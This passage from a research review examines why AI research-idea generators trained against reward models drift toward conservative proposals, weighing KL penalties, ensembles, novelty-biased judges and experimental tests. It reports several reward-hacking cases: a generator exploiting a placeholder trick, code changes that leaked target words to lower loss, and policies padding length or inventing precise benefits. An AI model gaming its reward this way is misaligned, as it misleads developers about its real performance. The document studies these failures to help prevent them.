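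Li and colleagues extend the result to other measures, including Pearson's chi-squared divergence, but this part of the argument looks mistaken. For chi-squared, their substitution turns the bonus into $\beta$ times the divergence. The divergence is lowest where the policy equals the reference model, so maximizing the bonus pushes the policy away from that model. So whether an exploration bonus becomes conservative depends on which measure of drift the developer chooses.

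Li and colleagues offset the pull by adding a bonus term that depends on the reference model. In its simplest version for the ordinary KL penalty, the bonus is $-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\pi(y)]$. This lowers the probability of each output in proportion to how often the reference model writes it, by 0.1 for A and 0.0001 for B in the example, and rarer ideas can gain the probability that A loses. They apply the bonus only to responses that lost their comparisons, so that it doesn't suppress good ones.

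On chat tasks, the gains were modest. With the KL penalty, the best version raised one model's win rate against its starting point from 78.4% to 81.0%, and another's from 73.1% to 75.0%. The trained policies sampled more responses that the reference model rarely produces, but the variety of their word sequences hardly changed.

The gains were larger in mathematics, where Li and colleagues kept only the 12,000 training problems that the reference model had failed to solve in two attempts. Given 16 attempts per problem, models trained with the bonus solved an average of 62% to 63% of the problems across three test sets, compared with 57% without it. A program labeled the answers by checking them. Correct solutions to the training problems were not extremely rare, since a model that solves a problem one time in ten will still fail twice in a row 81% of the time. But the experiment supports the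 view in the setting where it most naturally applies, when good outputs are uncommon and a reliable test exists.

The repaired bonus is an imperfect guide to research ideas because it treats whatever the reference model seldom writes as unexplored. It would give the same encouragement to a published line of work that the model rarely mentions, to rare nonsense, and to an idea that nobody has had, so tests are needed to tell them apart.

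### Research ideas that a computer can test

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that tests ideas about language models by experiment. A policy describes an idea in plain language, another language model writes the code, and a cluster of computers runs it. The reward is the measured result, so there is no reward model for the policy to exploit.

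The experiments use two tasks. In the pre-training task, the policy proposes improvements to the training of a small, 124-million-parameter language model. Each run lasts 25 minutes on eight high-end chips, and the reward is 1 divided by the model's final loss, a measure of its prediction error. In the post-training task, the policy proposes improvements to a reinforcement-learning method that teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve math problems, and the reward is the model's accuracy on held-out problems. Ideas range from changing one setting to designing a new algorithm. An idea whose code fails receives a reward of zero.

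Si and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on these rewards. On the post-training task, the average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds. On the pre-training task, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The best result in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend on either task. (*Continually self-improving AI* appears to describe the same experiment.)

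The ideas became much less varied. In the pre-training task, versions of two stock ideas (swapping one standard normalization layer for another and averaging the model's parameters over recent checkpoints) rose from 51 of 128 proposals at the start to 119 of 128 in the last round. The policy's reasoning before each proposal also became much shorter. Early in training, ideas that followed long reasoning had failed to run more often, and Si and colleagues suspect that long reasoning goes with complicated ideas.

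Much of the improvement in average reward may come from avoiding failures. The unmodified pre-training code would earn a reward of about 0.307. If every idea that ran had only matched that reward, the increase in the share of working code from 63% to 80% would have produced the entire rise in the average from 0.194 to 0.246.

So research conservatism appeared here with no ensemble and no penalty on uncertainty, and testing every idea did not prevent it. This happened because the training objective rewards the average result, while a laboratory that tests many ideas and keeps the best one cares about the maximum. Suppose every safe idea scores 1, while each bold idea has a 1% chance of scoring 3 and otherwise scores 0. The average score of a safe idea is then about 33 times that of a bold one. But a batch with one safe idea and 127 bold ones contains at least one 3 about 72% of the time, so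 its best result averages 2.44, compared with 1 for a batch of only safe ideas. Average-reward training moves toward the safe batch, even though Weitzman's rule would choose the mostly bold one if tests took few enough resources.

Si and colleagues tried to restore variety on the post-training task by penalizing proposals for sharing words with those of the previous round. Similarity between rounds stayed steady, and the reward generally rose, but not markedly faster than in the main run. Rewarding longer output kept the reasoning from getting shorter, but the reward stopped improving. Showing the policy a sample of earlier results did not clearly help either. They stopped all three attempts early, so the results are only weak evidence that these methods fail. Word overlap is a crude measure of originality, since a policy can lower it by rewording the same idea.

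Evolutionary search, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, worked much better. In each round, part of the budget went to variations on ideas that had beaten the baseline. The rest went to exploration, in which the model received a random sample of past ideas with instructions to propose something completely different. Exploration's share of the budget started at half and shrank over time. Within ten rounds, accuracy on the post-training task rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. On the pre-training task, the time needed to reach a target loss fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although the best human solution took only 2.1. With GPT-5, three rounds of search also clearly beat best-of-N sampling with the same number of ideas.

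One comparison in the search results bears directly on whether to judge ideas by their average. Si and colleagues divided the pre-training ideas into changes to existing settings and algorithmic ideas that needed new code. The table gives the final loss, where lower is better.

| Model proposing the ideas | Settings, average | New code, average | Settings, best | New code, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
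| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.894 | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.251 | 3.679 | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 3.329 | 3.419 | 3.147 | 3.141 |

For all three models, ideas that needed new code did worse on average than changes of settings, but the best of them matched or beat the best change of settings. A laboratory that funded only changes of settings because of their better average would have missed the top result from two of the models. The margins are small, though, and between 69% and 91% of the ideas needed new code, which gave that category more chances to produce the top result. On the post-training task, Sonnet found its best result by tuning settings. An idea can also need new code without being very original. Newer models have since replaced all three, and only Opus kept improving throughout the search.

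### Slow, costly and misleading tests

Ideas in this kind of research are unusually easy to test, because a run takes minutes and produces a numerical result. Even so, each round of reinforcement learning on the pre-training task used 1,024 chips. At 25 minutes per run, 68 rounds take about 29,000 chip-hours, even though the model is tiny by current standards.

The cost of testing matters more when good ideas are rare. If the familiar project is worth 1.0 and a successful unfamiliar idea is worth 3, testing an idea that succeeds with probability $p$ is worthwhile only if the test costs less than $2p$. This limit is 0.6 when $p$ is 0.3, but only 0.04 when one unfamiliar idea in 50 works. An optimistic rule that adds a bonus for disagreement doesn't account for this base rate, so it will spend most of its budget on nonsense if most unfamiliar ideas are nonsense. The spending can still be worthwhile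 if the payoff is very large. At the original cost of 0.2, the one-in-50 idea would need a payoff above 11.

Delay also reduces the value of a test. Citations take years to accumulate, so a laboratory that uses them as the test result has to wait. If a payoff loses 10% of its value for each year of delay, and the laboratory does no other work in the meantime, the test that cost 0.2 and raised the expected payoff to 1.6 stops being worthwhile after about 2.7 years. A faster substitute, such as a citation forecast, reintroduces the reward model whose errors made the test necessary.

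A test can be biased against unusual ideas. Si and colleagues had GPT-5 write the code for ideas that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had proposed for the post-training task, and 42% of the ideas ran. When Sonnet wrote the code for the same ideas, 84% ran. A score of zero can therefore reflect the programmer's limits rather than the idea's, and they report that failures mostly involved complicated changes or outside software. In the first example, a test that wrongly failed half of the good projects would lower the highest worthwhile cost from 0.6 to 0.3. The harm is greater if the results also train the policy, because the policy then learns to avoid ideas that are hard to implement. A developer could reduce this bias by recording a failed run as missing evidence and trying again with another programmer, though this would require more runs.

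Running an experiment doesn't rule out reward hacking either. During early development, proposed changes to the small model's attention mechanism several times let it see the words it was supposed to predict, which lowered the measured loss without improving the model. Si and colleagues responded by freezing the evaluation settings and making the model predict one word at a time. They could fix the test because they knew what a valid prediction looked like. They did not check whether the winning ideas still help with larger models or other data. A search that optimizes results on a small model could therefore overoptimize, finding ideas that help the small model but not larger ones.

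The forum commenter's advice also assumes that a safe small version of the plan exists. Cohen and Hutter's agent would hand even a small experiment to its mentor if it had never been done before. That is needlessly strict for most proposals about small language models, but a trial of a new pathogen or of an AI system with new capabilities could do damage before it produced a result.

It may be impossible to test conceptual work decisively. Idea B, the comparison between neural networks and ecological succession, makes some predictions that a laboratory could check, such as the order in which a network acquires its abilities. But the comparison might still help later researchers think about training if those predictions failed, and it might lead nowhere even if they held. A new definition, or a new way of framing a problem, may not allow even a partial test like this. The laboratory would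 then have to ask experts for their opinions, which could be a source of conservatism in addition to any penalty for uncertainty.

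## The view that conservatism comes from the judges, not the defenses

An unfamiliar idea can score below a familiar one because its estimated value is uncertain and a defense lowers its score for that uncertainty. It can also score lower because the reward model's estimate of its value is low, whether or not that estimate is certain. The defenses cause only the first kind of loss. If the experts, citations or language models that a reward model is based on already undervalue unfamiliar work, a developer who removes every defense will still get conservative proposals.

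### A low estimate without a deduction

Suppose the five judges from the earlier example, who scored the familiar idea A and the ecological idea B, also score another unfamiliar idea, D. Its true value is 1.5, but the judges give it 0.6, 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.6, and the variance is only 0.036 because the judges largely agree.

| Weight on the variance penalty | A (familiar) | B (judges disagree) | D (judges agree it is poor) |
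|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 2$ | 0.99 | −0.49 | 0.53 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 1.00 | 1.70 | 0.60 |

Setting the penalty to zero moves B from last place to first. D gains 0.07 but stays 0.4 behind A. An optimism bonus would hardly help D either, because it would have to be 12.5 times the variance for D to match A.

Weakening the KL penalty would make the policy propose D less often. If the reference model proposes A and D equally often, the formula for the best policy lowers D's odds against A by a factor of $e^{0.4/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.2$, the trained policy still proposes D about once for every seven times it proposes A, but at $\beta = 0.01$ the factor is $e^{40}$ and D practically disappears. The KL penalty preserves whatever the reference model proposes, including unfamiliar ideas that the judges underrate.

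A developer can tell which kind of loss occurred by recording the mean and the deduction separately for each unfamiliar proposal that loses. If most of these proposals would also lose at $\lambda = 0$, relaxing the defenses will do little to reduce conservatism.

### Whether human judges undervalue new ideas

The best experimental evidence comes from grant review. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. A reward model trained on specialists' scores would therefore learn from the harsher graders.

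*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier working paper, found that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a medical proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of this drop. Further tests suggested that the drop came from the information evaluators had rather than from strategic scoring.

The effect of a 4.5-point loss grows with the strength of selection. If scores follow a normal distribution, the loss is about 0.16 standard deviations. It would lower a proposal's chance of reaching the top tenth from 10% to 7.5%, and its chance of reaching the top thousandth from 0.1% to 0.058%. A laboratory that keeps the best of 1,000 generated ideas would lose about 40% of the novel winners it should have had, even with no defense in place.

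Evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, so the penalty for novelty can't be explained by novel proposals happening to go to strict evaluators. Nobody can assign novelty at random, though, so the novel proposals may have been worse. Boudreau and colleagues report that the penalty remained after various controls for unobserved quality, which makes a real bias likely but not certain.

Evidence from journals points the other way. *Is novel research worth doing?*, by Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, examined peer review at 49 journals. According to Wadley's University of Michigan account of the study, *Journal editors reviewers don't show bias against novelty*, peer review favored novel research that was well situated in the existing literature, and reviewers did not disagree more about the more novel manuscripts. In a 2021 version, Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers at the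 top journal selected neither for nor against novelty, but the editors selected strongly for it, even after the analysis accounted for quality.

The two sets of findings are compatible. A journal reviewer sees finished results, while a grant evaluator, like the reward model for an idea generator, has to guess whether the work will succeed. The journals also received only work that someone had chosen to finish and submit. The grant experiment is therefore the better guide for proposals, though it covers only one university. The journal study suggests that the choice of label matters, since a reward model trained on editors' decisions might learn a preference for novelty that one trained on reviewers' scores would lack.

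Citation counts over a limited period favor work that scientists recognize quickly, and Wang and Veugelers, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found strong evidence of delayed recognition for novel papers. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over an unlimited future, but in practice they use a limited period. The larger version of Scientific Judge was right on 83.1% of 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after its training period. This shows that its judgment carries over to later work, but the test has the same bias, because papers that recent have had no time for late recognition. High average accuracy can also hide a bias against rare cases. If an unusual paper appears in 2% of the pairs and the judge gets all of those wrong, its accuracy falls by at most two percentage points.

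### Language models that settle on the middle

Some idea generators train on a language model's judgments instead of expert scores or citations. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) tested how well such models judge novelty. They used a collection of 1,381 machine-learning ideas, each with related work and a human rating from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Six proprietary models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI rated ideas from the test portion.

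The ratings clustered at 3 and 4. Five of the six models never correctly identified an idea in the lowest or highest class. The best model's F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged 17.1 out of 100 across the five classes.

The models' written reasons were much better than their ratings, covering 61% to 70% of the novel aspects the experts had pointed out. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about novelty than their ratings express, and their method tries to extract it. It stops an open-weight model at the end of its reasoning and feeds the model's internal state to a simple classifier trained on the human ratings. The classifier's output is added to the text, and the model then writes its justification. F1 scores were on average 22.3% higher than with the best alternative method, and the models began to recognize some ideas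 at both extremes.

Better ways of reading the judge can thus reduce this bias without any change to the defenses. But the best score with the new method was still only 25.2, which leaves much room for improvement. The experiment also covers only machine learning, and it measures judgments of novelty, not of value.

A judge that pulls every novelty rating toward the middle keeps the ideas in the same order, so it does harm only when the reward includes other criteria. For example, a judge might rate feasibility correctly but report only 30% of an idea's distance from the middle novelty rating of 3.

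| Idea | True novelty | Feasibility | True total | Total with compressed novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Moderate | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Derivative | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7.4 |

The compression reverses the order, so training would favor the derivative idea. An ensemble of judges that all compress in the same way would favor it too.

### Bolder ideas or better exploits

If a developer weakens the defenses, the policy moves toward whatever the judge scores highest, which may be a bold idea or an exploit. Salimi and colleagues list a KL coefficient of 0 for their idea generator, and they saw both outcomes.

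In one training run, the average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the data, then rose sharply and leveled off near its maximum of 1 by the eleventh. The generator had settled on the placeholder trick described earlier, and its ideas had not improved. The team discovered the trick by reading samples that had earned full reward.

A strong KL penalty could have prevented this if the reference model rarely wrote such placeholders. But it would have suppressed an equally rare brilliant idea with the same reward just as much, so adjusting the penalty's strength alone cannot favor the idea over the placeholders.

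Salimi and colleagues repaired the judge instead. They compared more than 50 prompting strategies on 177 examples that seven experts had labeled. On those examples, an early judge that made a single call to a language model had a precision of 0.85 (the share of its rewards that were deserved) and a recall of 0.49 (the share of deserving ideas that it rewarded). The final panel had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.30. For every 100 deserving ideas, the early judge would reward 49, along with about 9 undeserving ones, while the panel would reward 30 and no undeserving ones.

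This strictness makes it harder to separate estimates from defenses. Salimi and colleagues chose it to prevent reward hacking, so it is a defense, but it works by lowering estimates and has no coefficient that a developer could set to zero. The pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues works similarly. "Deserving" also has a narrow meaning here, because a better solution that doesn't match the accepted paper earns nothing. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favor proposals that resemble well-known literature over creative ones that would shift a paradigm.

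Even so, human experts who rated proposals for 30 open questions from doctoral students found the trained model's ideas more novel. On a five-point scale, the trained model averaged 3.43 for novelty, against 2.83 for the base model, and 3.13 for feasibility, against 3.29. Part of the difference in novelty may come from selection, since the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and picked the one it rated most novel. In a separate evaluation by a language model on 2024 conference papers, training accounted for 0.37 of a 0.51-point gain in novelty and selection for the rest.

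The run with the placeholders probably also had no KL penalty. If so, the same weak defense allowed an exploit under one judge and more novel ideas under another. This supports the view that the judge matters more than the defense, although the change of judge was a repair made during development, not a controlled comparison.

Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, built novelty into the reward. Their policy receives only the title of a US National Science Foundation research award. Before writing a proposal, it can search the literature, simulate a debate or challenge an assumption, each at one of five levels of boldness. GPT-4.1 scores the proposal for distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance, weighted equally. The KL coefficient is 0.001, as weak as the one Tong and colleagues used for their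 generator.

The foundation does not publish the original proposals, so GPT-5.1 reconstructed a plausible one for each award from its abstract, outcome report and likely resulting papers. To score originality, GPT-5.1 then compared each generated proposal with the reconstruction, in random order, and chose the more original one. Its prompt included the closest existing paper to each proposal and instructions to penalize close resemblance. Scientific Judge separately predicted which of the two would attract more citations. The table shows how often proposals from the 8-billion-parameter model won.

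| Version of the model | Originality | Predicted citations |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, writing directly | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Untrained, with levels of boldness | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| Trained, without levels of boldness | 46.6% | 24.9% |
| Trained, with levels of boldness | 56.3% | 29.9% |
| Trained, with a further reward for exploratory steps | 61.6% | 26.2% |

Offering the untrained model bolder actions added less than two points of originality, while training against a judge that rewarded novelty added more than 50. Variety grew too. On an index of how evenly proposals covered seven kinds of research approach, where 1 is the maximum, the model rose from 0.74 to 0.94. (Weak defenses don't guarantee this, since the proposals in the experiment by Si and colleagues narrowed even when measured results replaced the judge.)

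These gains are in measured originality, and nobody carried out the proposals. Some of the gains could be exploits, because the training judge and the scoring judge come from the same developer and had similar instructions, so a style that scored well with one might also score well with the other. In a study with two human annotators and 33 comparisons, GPT-5.1 agreed with the annotators on originality about 72% of the time.

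One proposal from the version with the extra reward shows that boldness and exploitation can occur together. It suggested putting deliberate errors into video lectures for students to find and correct. Kargupta and colleagues considered it the most novel of the four proposals they compared on that topic. But it also reported precise benefits that nobody could verify, including a 3.5-sigma improvement in retention. A judge that rewards confident detail would encourage such numbers, though one example isn't enough to establish that this is why they appeared.

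The two scores in the table also differ for the same proposals. The main trained version won 56.3% of the comparisons on originality but only 29.9% on predicted citations. Scientific Judge was told to assume that the reconstruction was the older work, which may have given the reconstruction an advantage. Still, a laboratory that used the citation judge as its reward would have had less reason to keep many of these proposals, whatever its KL coefficient. Kargupta and colleagues did not vary that coefficient, so their experiment shows what a different reward can do under a weak defense, but not the effect of weakening the defense under the same reward.

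### How a penalty can compound a judge's bias

Someone who blames the defenses can reply that the two kinds of loss have a common source. Ideas that judges rarely endorse seldom get funded or published, so they leave few records. A reward model trained on the surviving records may give a similar new idea a low estimate and also be very uncertain about it. A penalty on uncertainty then lowers the idea's score further, so the judges' bias counts against it twice.

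The size of this second deduction depends on how harsh the judges were. Suppose scientists write 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar proposals of equal quality, and funders support 100 of the familiar ones. With the simplified uncertainty measure from Zhang and colleagues, $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ for $n$ records, the deduction for a familiar idea is about 0.10. If the funders were as biased as Boudreau and colleagues measured for one standard deviation of novelty, they would support about 75 unfamiliar projects, and the deduction for an unfamiliar idea would be 0.115, barely larger. If they supported only three, it would be 0.50. Compounding therefore becomes serious when the filter is much harsher than one round of grant review, for instance when scientists expect rejection and never write the proposal.

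It also requires the rejected ideas to be missing from the data. A developer could reduce the reward model's uncertainty by adding rejected proposals to the training set, with the reviewers' scores as labels. But the model would then learn to predict the reviewers' low scores, and unfamiliar ideas would rank poorly because of the reward estimate itself instead of the deduction for uncertainty.

Correcting the estimate alone may not be enough either. Suppose the corrected estimate is 1.0 for both kinds of idea, but the unfamiliar kind has three records and the familiar kind has 100. After the deduction, the unfamiliar idea would score 0.50 and the familiar one 0.90. New labels from a less biased source, such as experiments on unfamiliar proposals, would address both problems, because each label moves the estimate toward the true value and reduces the deduction.

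## Does a reward model's uncertainty detect novelty or error?

A penalty on uncertainty reduces originality only a little if uncertainty is high mainly for reward hacks, but a lot if it is high for anything unfamiliar. In the worst case, uncertainty is low for hacks and high for new ideas, so the penalty removes good proposals and leaves the hacks. Much of the disagreement between the four views is about which of these is true, and the most detailed evidence comes from experiments on chat and summaries.

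### Disagreement among 25 reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how much reward models vary when only the random seed changes. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, which determined each model's initial parameters and the sample of text it learned from. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times on that task's labeled data, again changing only the seed. This produced 25 reward models per task at each size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a document.

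On held-out examples that resembled the training data, the 25 models performed almost identically. At the largest size, their accuracy on pairs of Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

Optimization exposed large differences between reward models. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time, at every size. Reward models from other pretraining runs also scored a model's top picks much lower than that model did, while reward models from the same run shared more of its overestimates.

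During reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, the reward models' rankings of the policy's outputs agreed less and less. Agreement was lowest when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs. Some of this decline may not reflect growing uncertainty. A trained policy's outputs are probably closer to one another in quality, and even reliable models will rank outputs of nearly equal quality differently.

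Ensembles of five reward models helped, especially when the members had different pretraining seeds. In best-of-N sampling on the Reddit task, the outputs chosen by a single large reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members differed in their pretraining seeds raised it to 90%.

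Both figures are for ensembles that used the plain mean, which doesn't penalize disagreement. Subtracting the standard deviation made little difference, and taking the minimum was worse overall. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging out individual errors, which is encouraging for a laboratory that wants to keep unfamiliar ideas. This result may not hold when the labels are poor, since Coste and colleagues found that optimizing against the plain mean led to overoptimization when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

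Some reward hacks persisted even when the reward models in the ensemble had different pretraining seeds. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected conversation replies in the training data, but about 50% of replies after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post. In the factual-consistency task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

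Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these habits to errors that all the reward models share. The evidence is strongest for length and missing numbers, because policies trained separately against each member all developed the same habit. It is weaker for lists, where only three of the five members produced a share of lists near 50%, so a penalty on disagreement might have helped. These tests used the ensemble's plain mean, so they don't directly measure what such a penalty would have caught.

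### Why shared data produces shared errors

Let $r^*(y)$ be the true value of an output $y$, $s(y)$ an error that all the reward models make, and $u_i(y)$ an error specific to model $i$. The model's score is then

$$R_i(y) = r^*(y) + s(y) + u_i(y), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_i(y) - R_{\text{mean}}(y) = u_i(y) - u_{\text{mean}}(y).$$

The shared error $s$ cancels in these differences, so no penalty based on them can detect it, however many models the ensemble contains. For the hack C in the earlier example, $s$ is large and positive while the individual errors are small. A good idea that all the judges underrate has a negative $s$ and also produces little disagreement.

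Reward models trained with different seeds still learn from the same preference labels. In the Reddit data, people preferred slightly longer summaries. Suppose five reward models learn to add 0.050, 0.051, 0.049, 0.050 and 0.050 points for each word beyond a typical length of 30. For an 80-word summary, they add between 2.45 and 2.55 points. If the extra length is worth nothing, all five are wrong by about 2.5 points, but the variance of their scores is only 0.001.

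Now suppose a research abstract uses a concept from ecology that appears in only three training pairs. The data hardly constrain the concept's weight, so the five models might give it −0.5, 0.3, 1.0, 1.6 and 0.1 points. The variance is about 0.53, over 500 times as large as for the overlong summary. A variance penalty would therefore reduce the reward for the new concept and leave the reward for the hack almost unchanged.

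This example uses invented numbers and is simpler than a real reward model, but it illustrates how disagreement can be low when the data show a clear trend that doesn't hold beyond them. Eisenstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation, citing earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data.

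Measuring distance in the embedding doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Under the simplified measure from Zhang and colleagues, an output ten units out in a direction with 9,999 training examples has an uncertainty of $0.1b$, while an output one unit out in a direction with no examples has an uncertainty of $b$. A modest use of a new feature therefore gets ten times the uncertainty of an extreme version of a common one.

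Disagreement can also be an artifact of how the models learn. Comparisons show only differences in reward, so one model might score every follow-up to a paper three points lower than the others do. The minimum rule would then use only that model's scores, even if all five models ranked the ideas identically. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

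A laboratory could train its judges on different kinds of labels, such as citations, reviewers' scores and measured results, to expose shared errors, but the labels can share errors too. Tong and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter citation judge picked the submission with the higher review score in 88.5% of 611 pairs of machine-learning conference submissions. Reviewers evidently favor many of the same features that attract citations, so adding a judge trained on reviewers' scores might reveal few of the citation judge's mistakes. Experimental results would be a more independent check.

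### New ideas in ordinary prose

A reward model for research usually receives only a title and an abstract. A generator can describe a completely new idea in the same format, length and vocabulary as thousands of published papers. The reward model's score for that idea may be unreliable even if no detector flags the text as unusual. In that case, an uncertainty penalty would do little harm to originality, but it also wouldn't reveal that the score was unreliable.

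Indirect evidence on this comes from judges that score papers in fields they were not trained on. Tong and colleagues trained versions of their judge on computer science alone, then tested them on other fields. The table shows the accuracy of two judges of similar size.

| Starting model and test | Untrained | Trained on computer science only | Trained on all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (30 billion), physics | 64.4% | 70.9% | 81.2% |
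| Qwen3 (30 billion), all test fields | 69.7% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion), physics | 60.3% | 79.1% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion), all test fields | 63.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% |

Leaving out the other fields reduced the Qwen3 judge's performance by 10.3 points in physics and 6.3 points overall, but it barely reduced the Qwen2.5 judge's performance. A subject's absence from the reward data therefore doesn't always make the scores unreliable. Both starting models' pretraining data presumably included plenty of physics. A penalty based on distance from the reward data could lower the scores of physics papers that the Qwen2.5 judge assesses well.

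The comparison is imperfect because the narrower judges also had less data, since computer science supplied only about a tenth of the training pairs. Biology preprints, a source absent from the training data, were harder to judge. On 160 pairs of them, the Qwen3 judge trained on all fields was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 65.0% before training. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

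An unfamiliar field is also different from an unfamiliar idea. A routine physics paper resembles many earlier physics papers, and good papers in different fields may share features, such as a broadly useful method, that allow a reward model's judgments to transfer between fields. An idea that breaks with existing work may lack those features.

Accuracy on new papers has the same weakness. The Qwen3 judge was 83.1% accurate on papers from 2025. Memory can't explain this result, since the judge was still 81.4% accurate on 194 pairs published after the release of its underlying model. But most papers from 2025 extend papers from 2024. The test also used only pairs of papers from the same month and subfields in which one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other.

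If one paper in 1,000 is a radical departure, the 1,808 papers in that test include about two, too few to affect the overall figure. Measuring the judge's accuracy on radical departures to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 pairs that each include one, and getting those 100 would take a random sample of roughly 50,000 pairs.

The conference test made difficult cases even rarer. Tong and colleagues removed the half of the submissions with the most varied ratings, then kept only those in the top and bottom tenth by average rating. This gives clean labels, but it excludes the submissions that reviewers disagreed on most, where a judge's uncertainty would be most informative.

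*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing new ideas. It uses 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, about half from human experts and half from an AI system. Expert researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Excluding ties, the prediction system correctly judged whether an idea beat its baseline in 21 of 33 cases, or 63.6%. Because the sample is so small, the uncertainty ranges from about 47% to 80%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The ideas also all concern prompting, which is a narrow kind of novelty.

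An idea that was new when scientists proposed it may be familiar to a current model. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examines ideas from machine-learning submissions of 2022 and 2023, using novelty grades from the original reviewers. Although the prompts set the date to the submission deadline, six current models described 58% of the ideas with the highest novelty grade as already studied, compared with 28% of those with the lowest. In a separate check, the models showed signs of recognizing 72% of the most novel ideas and 33% of the least novel. This is probably because some novel papers became well known and entered the models' training data.

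Measuring a reward model's uncertainty on famous breakthroughs can mislead, because a reward model built on a current language model might be very confident about them after learning of their success. Memorization could also explain part of the finding by Schopf and colleagues that a model's internal state contains more information about novelty than its written ratings. Some of that information could be a memory of the paper, although the recognition check flagged only 3% to 29% of ideas for four models used in their method.

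Across the six systems, a highly novel idea received a higher novelty grade than an unoriginal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was almost the same for recognized and unrecognized ideas, so recognition alone doesn't explain it. Language models can therefore detect novelty in ordinary prose to some extent, but it is unclear whether a reward model's uncertainty reflects that ability.

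### What the caution detector responds to

Yu and colleagues trained their caution detector's predictor only on answers to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but the detector also reduced reward hacking on BigBench-Hard, which includes tasks with no mathematics.

This is surprising if the detector measures unfamiliar content, since every answer to a BigBench-Hard task has content that the predictor never learned. The explanation may be that best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same question, so unfamiliarity that comes from the question adds about the same penalty to every answer and doesn't affect the choice. The answers still differ in other ways, such as length, layout and whether they follow a familiar step-by-step pattern. A preference for typical form can transfer between subjects even when knowledge of the content does not.

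The published examples, a loan interest problem and a bird-counting problem, fit this explanation. In both, the reward model favored a wrong solution that lacked the required marker before the final answer, while the detector favored a correct solution that included it. Yu and colleagues see this as the detector correcting the reward model. But the correct solutions are also the ones in the right format, so we can't tell whether the detector responds to correctness or format. Separating the two would require testing a correct solution in the wrong format and a wrong solution in the right format.

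The detector probably doesn't respond to format alone, because it worked better with the reward model's features than with random ones. But those features can still reflect presentation, because reward models learn from presentation too.

If the same is true for research abstracts, the caution penalty would have little effect on a new idea in conventional prose. It would catch crude exploits, such as the placeholder text that fooled Salimi and colleagues' judge, but probably not a worthless abstract full of fashionable phrases. Among original proposals, it would mainly penalize those with an unusual form, such as a thought experiment or a question without a method. This prediction extrapolates from results on school mathematics, and nobody appears to have tested it on research.

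A developer who wanted to penalize content and not presentation could rewrite every proposal before scoring it. *TIGER* (2026), a system that learns the tastes of individual researchers, does something similar to stop persuasive wording from raising the reward. A separate language model restates each idea in neutral terms while keeping its scientific content, and the reward model scores the restatement. However, a language model that restates a strange idea may replace it with the nearest familiar one.

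### A direct test

A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that compares a reward model's uncertainty with the novelty of research ideas. Such an experiment would need to vary novelty and odd writing independently, because the two may often occur together in real proposals.

Researchers could start with 100 familiar and 100 novel ideas, graded by scientists in the field. They could draw these from the collection of graded ideas that Schopf and colleagues used, which *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) describes. Current models recognize many of those ideas, so it would be safer to collect unpublished ones or use reward models built on language models trained before the ideas were submitted.

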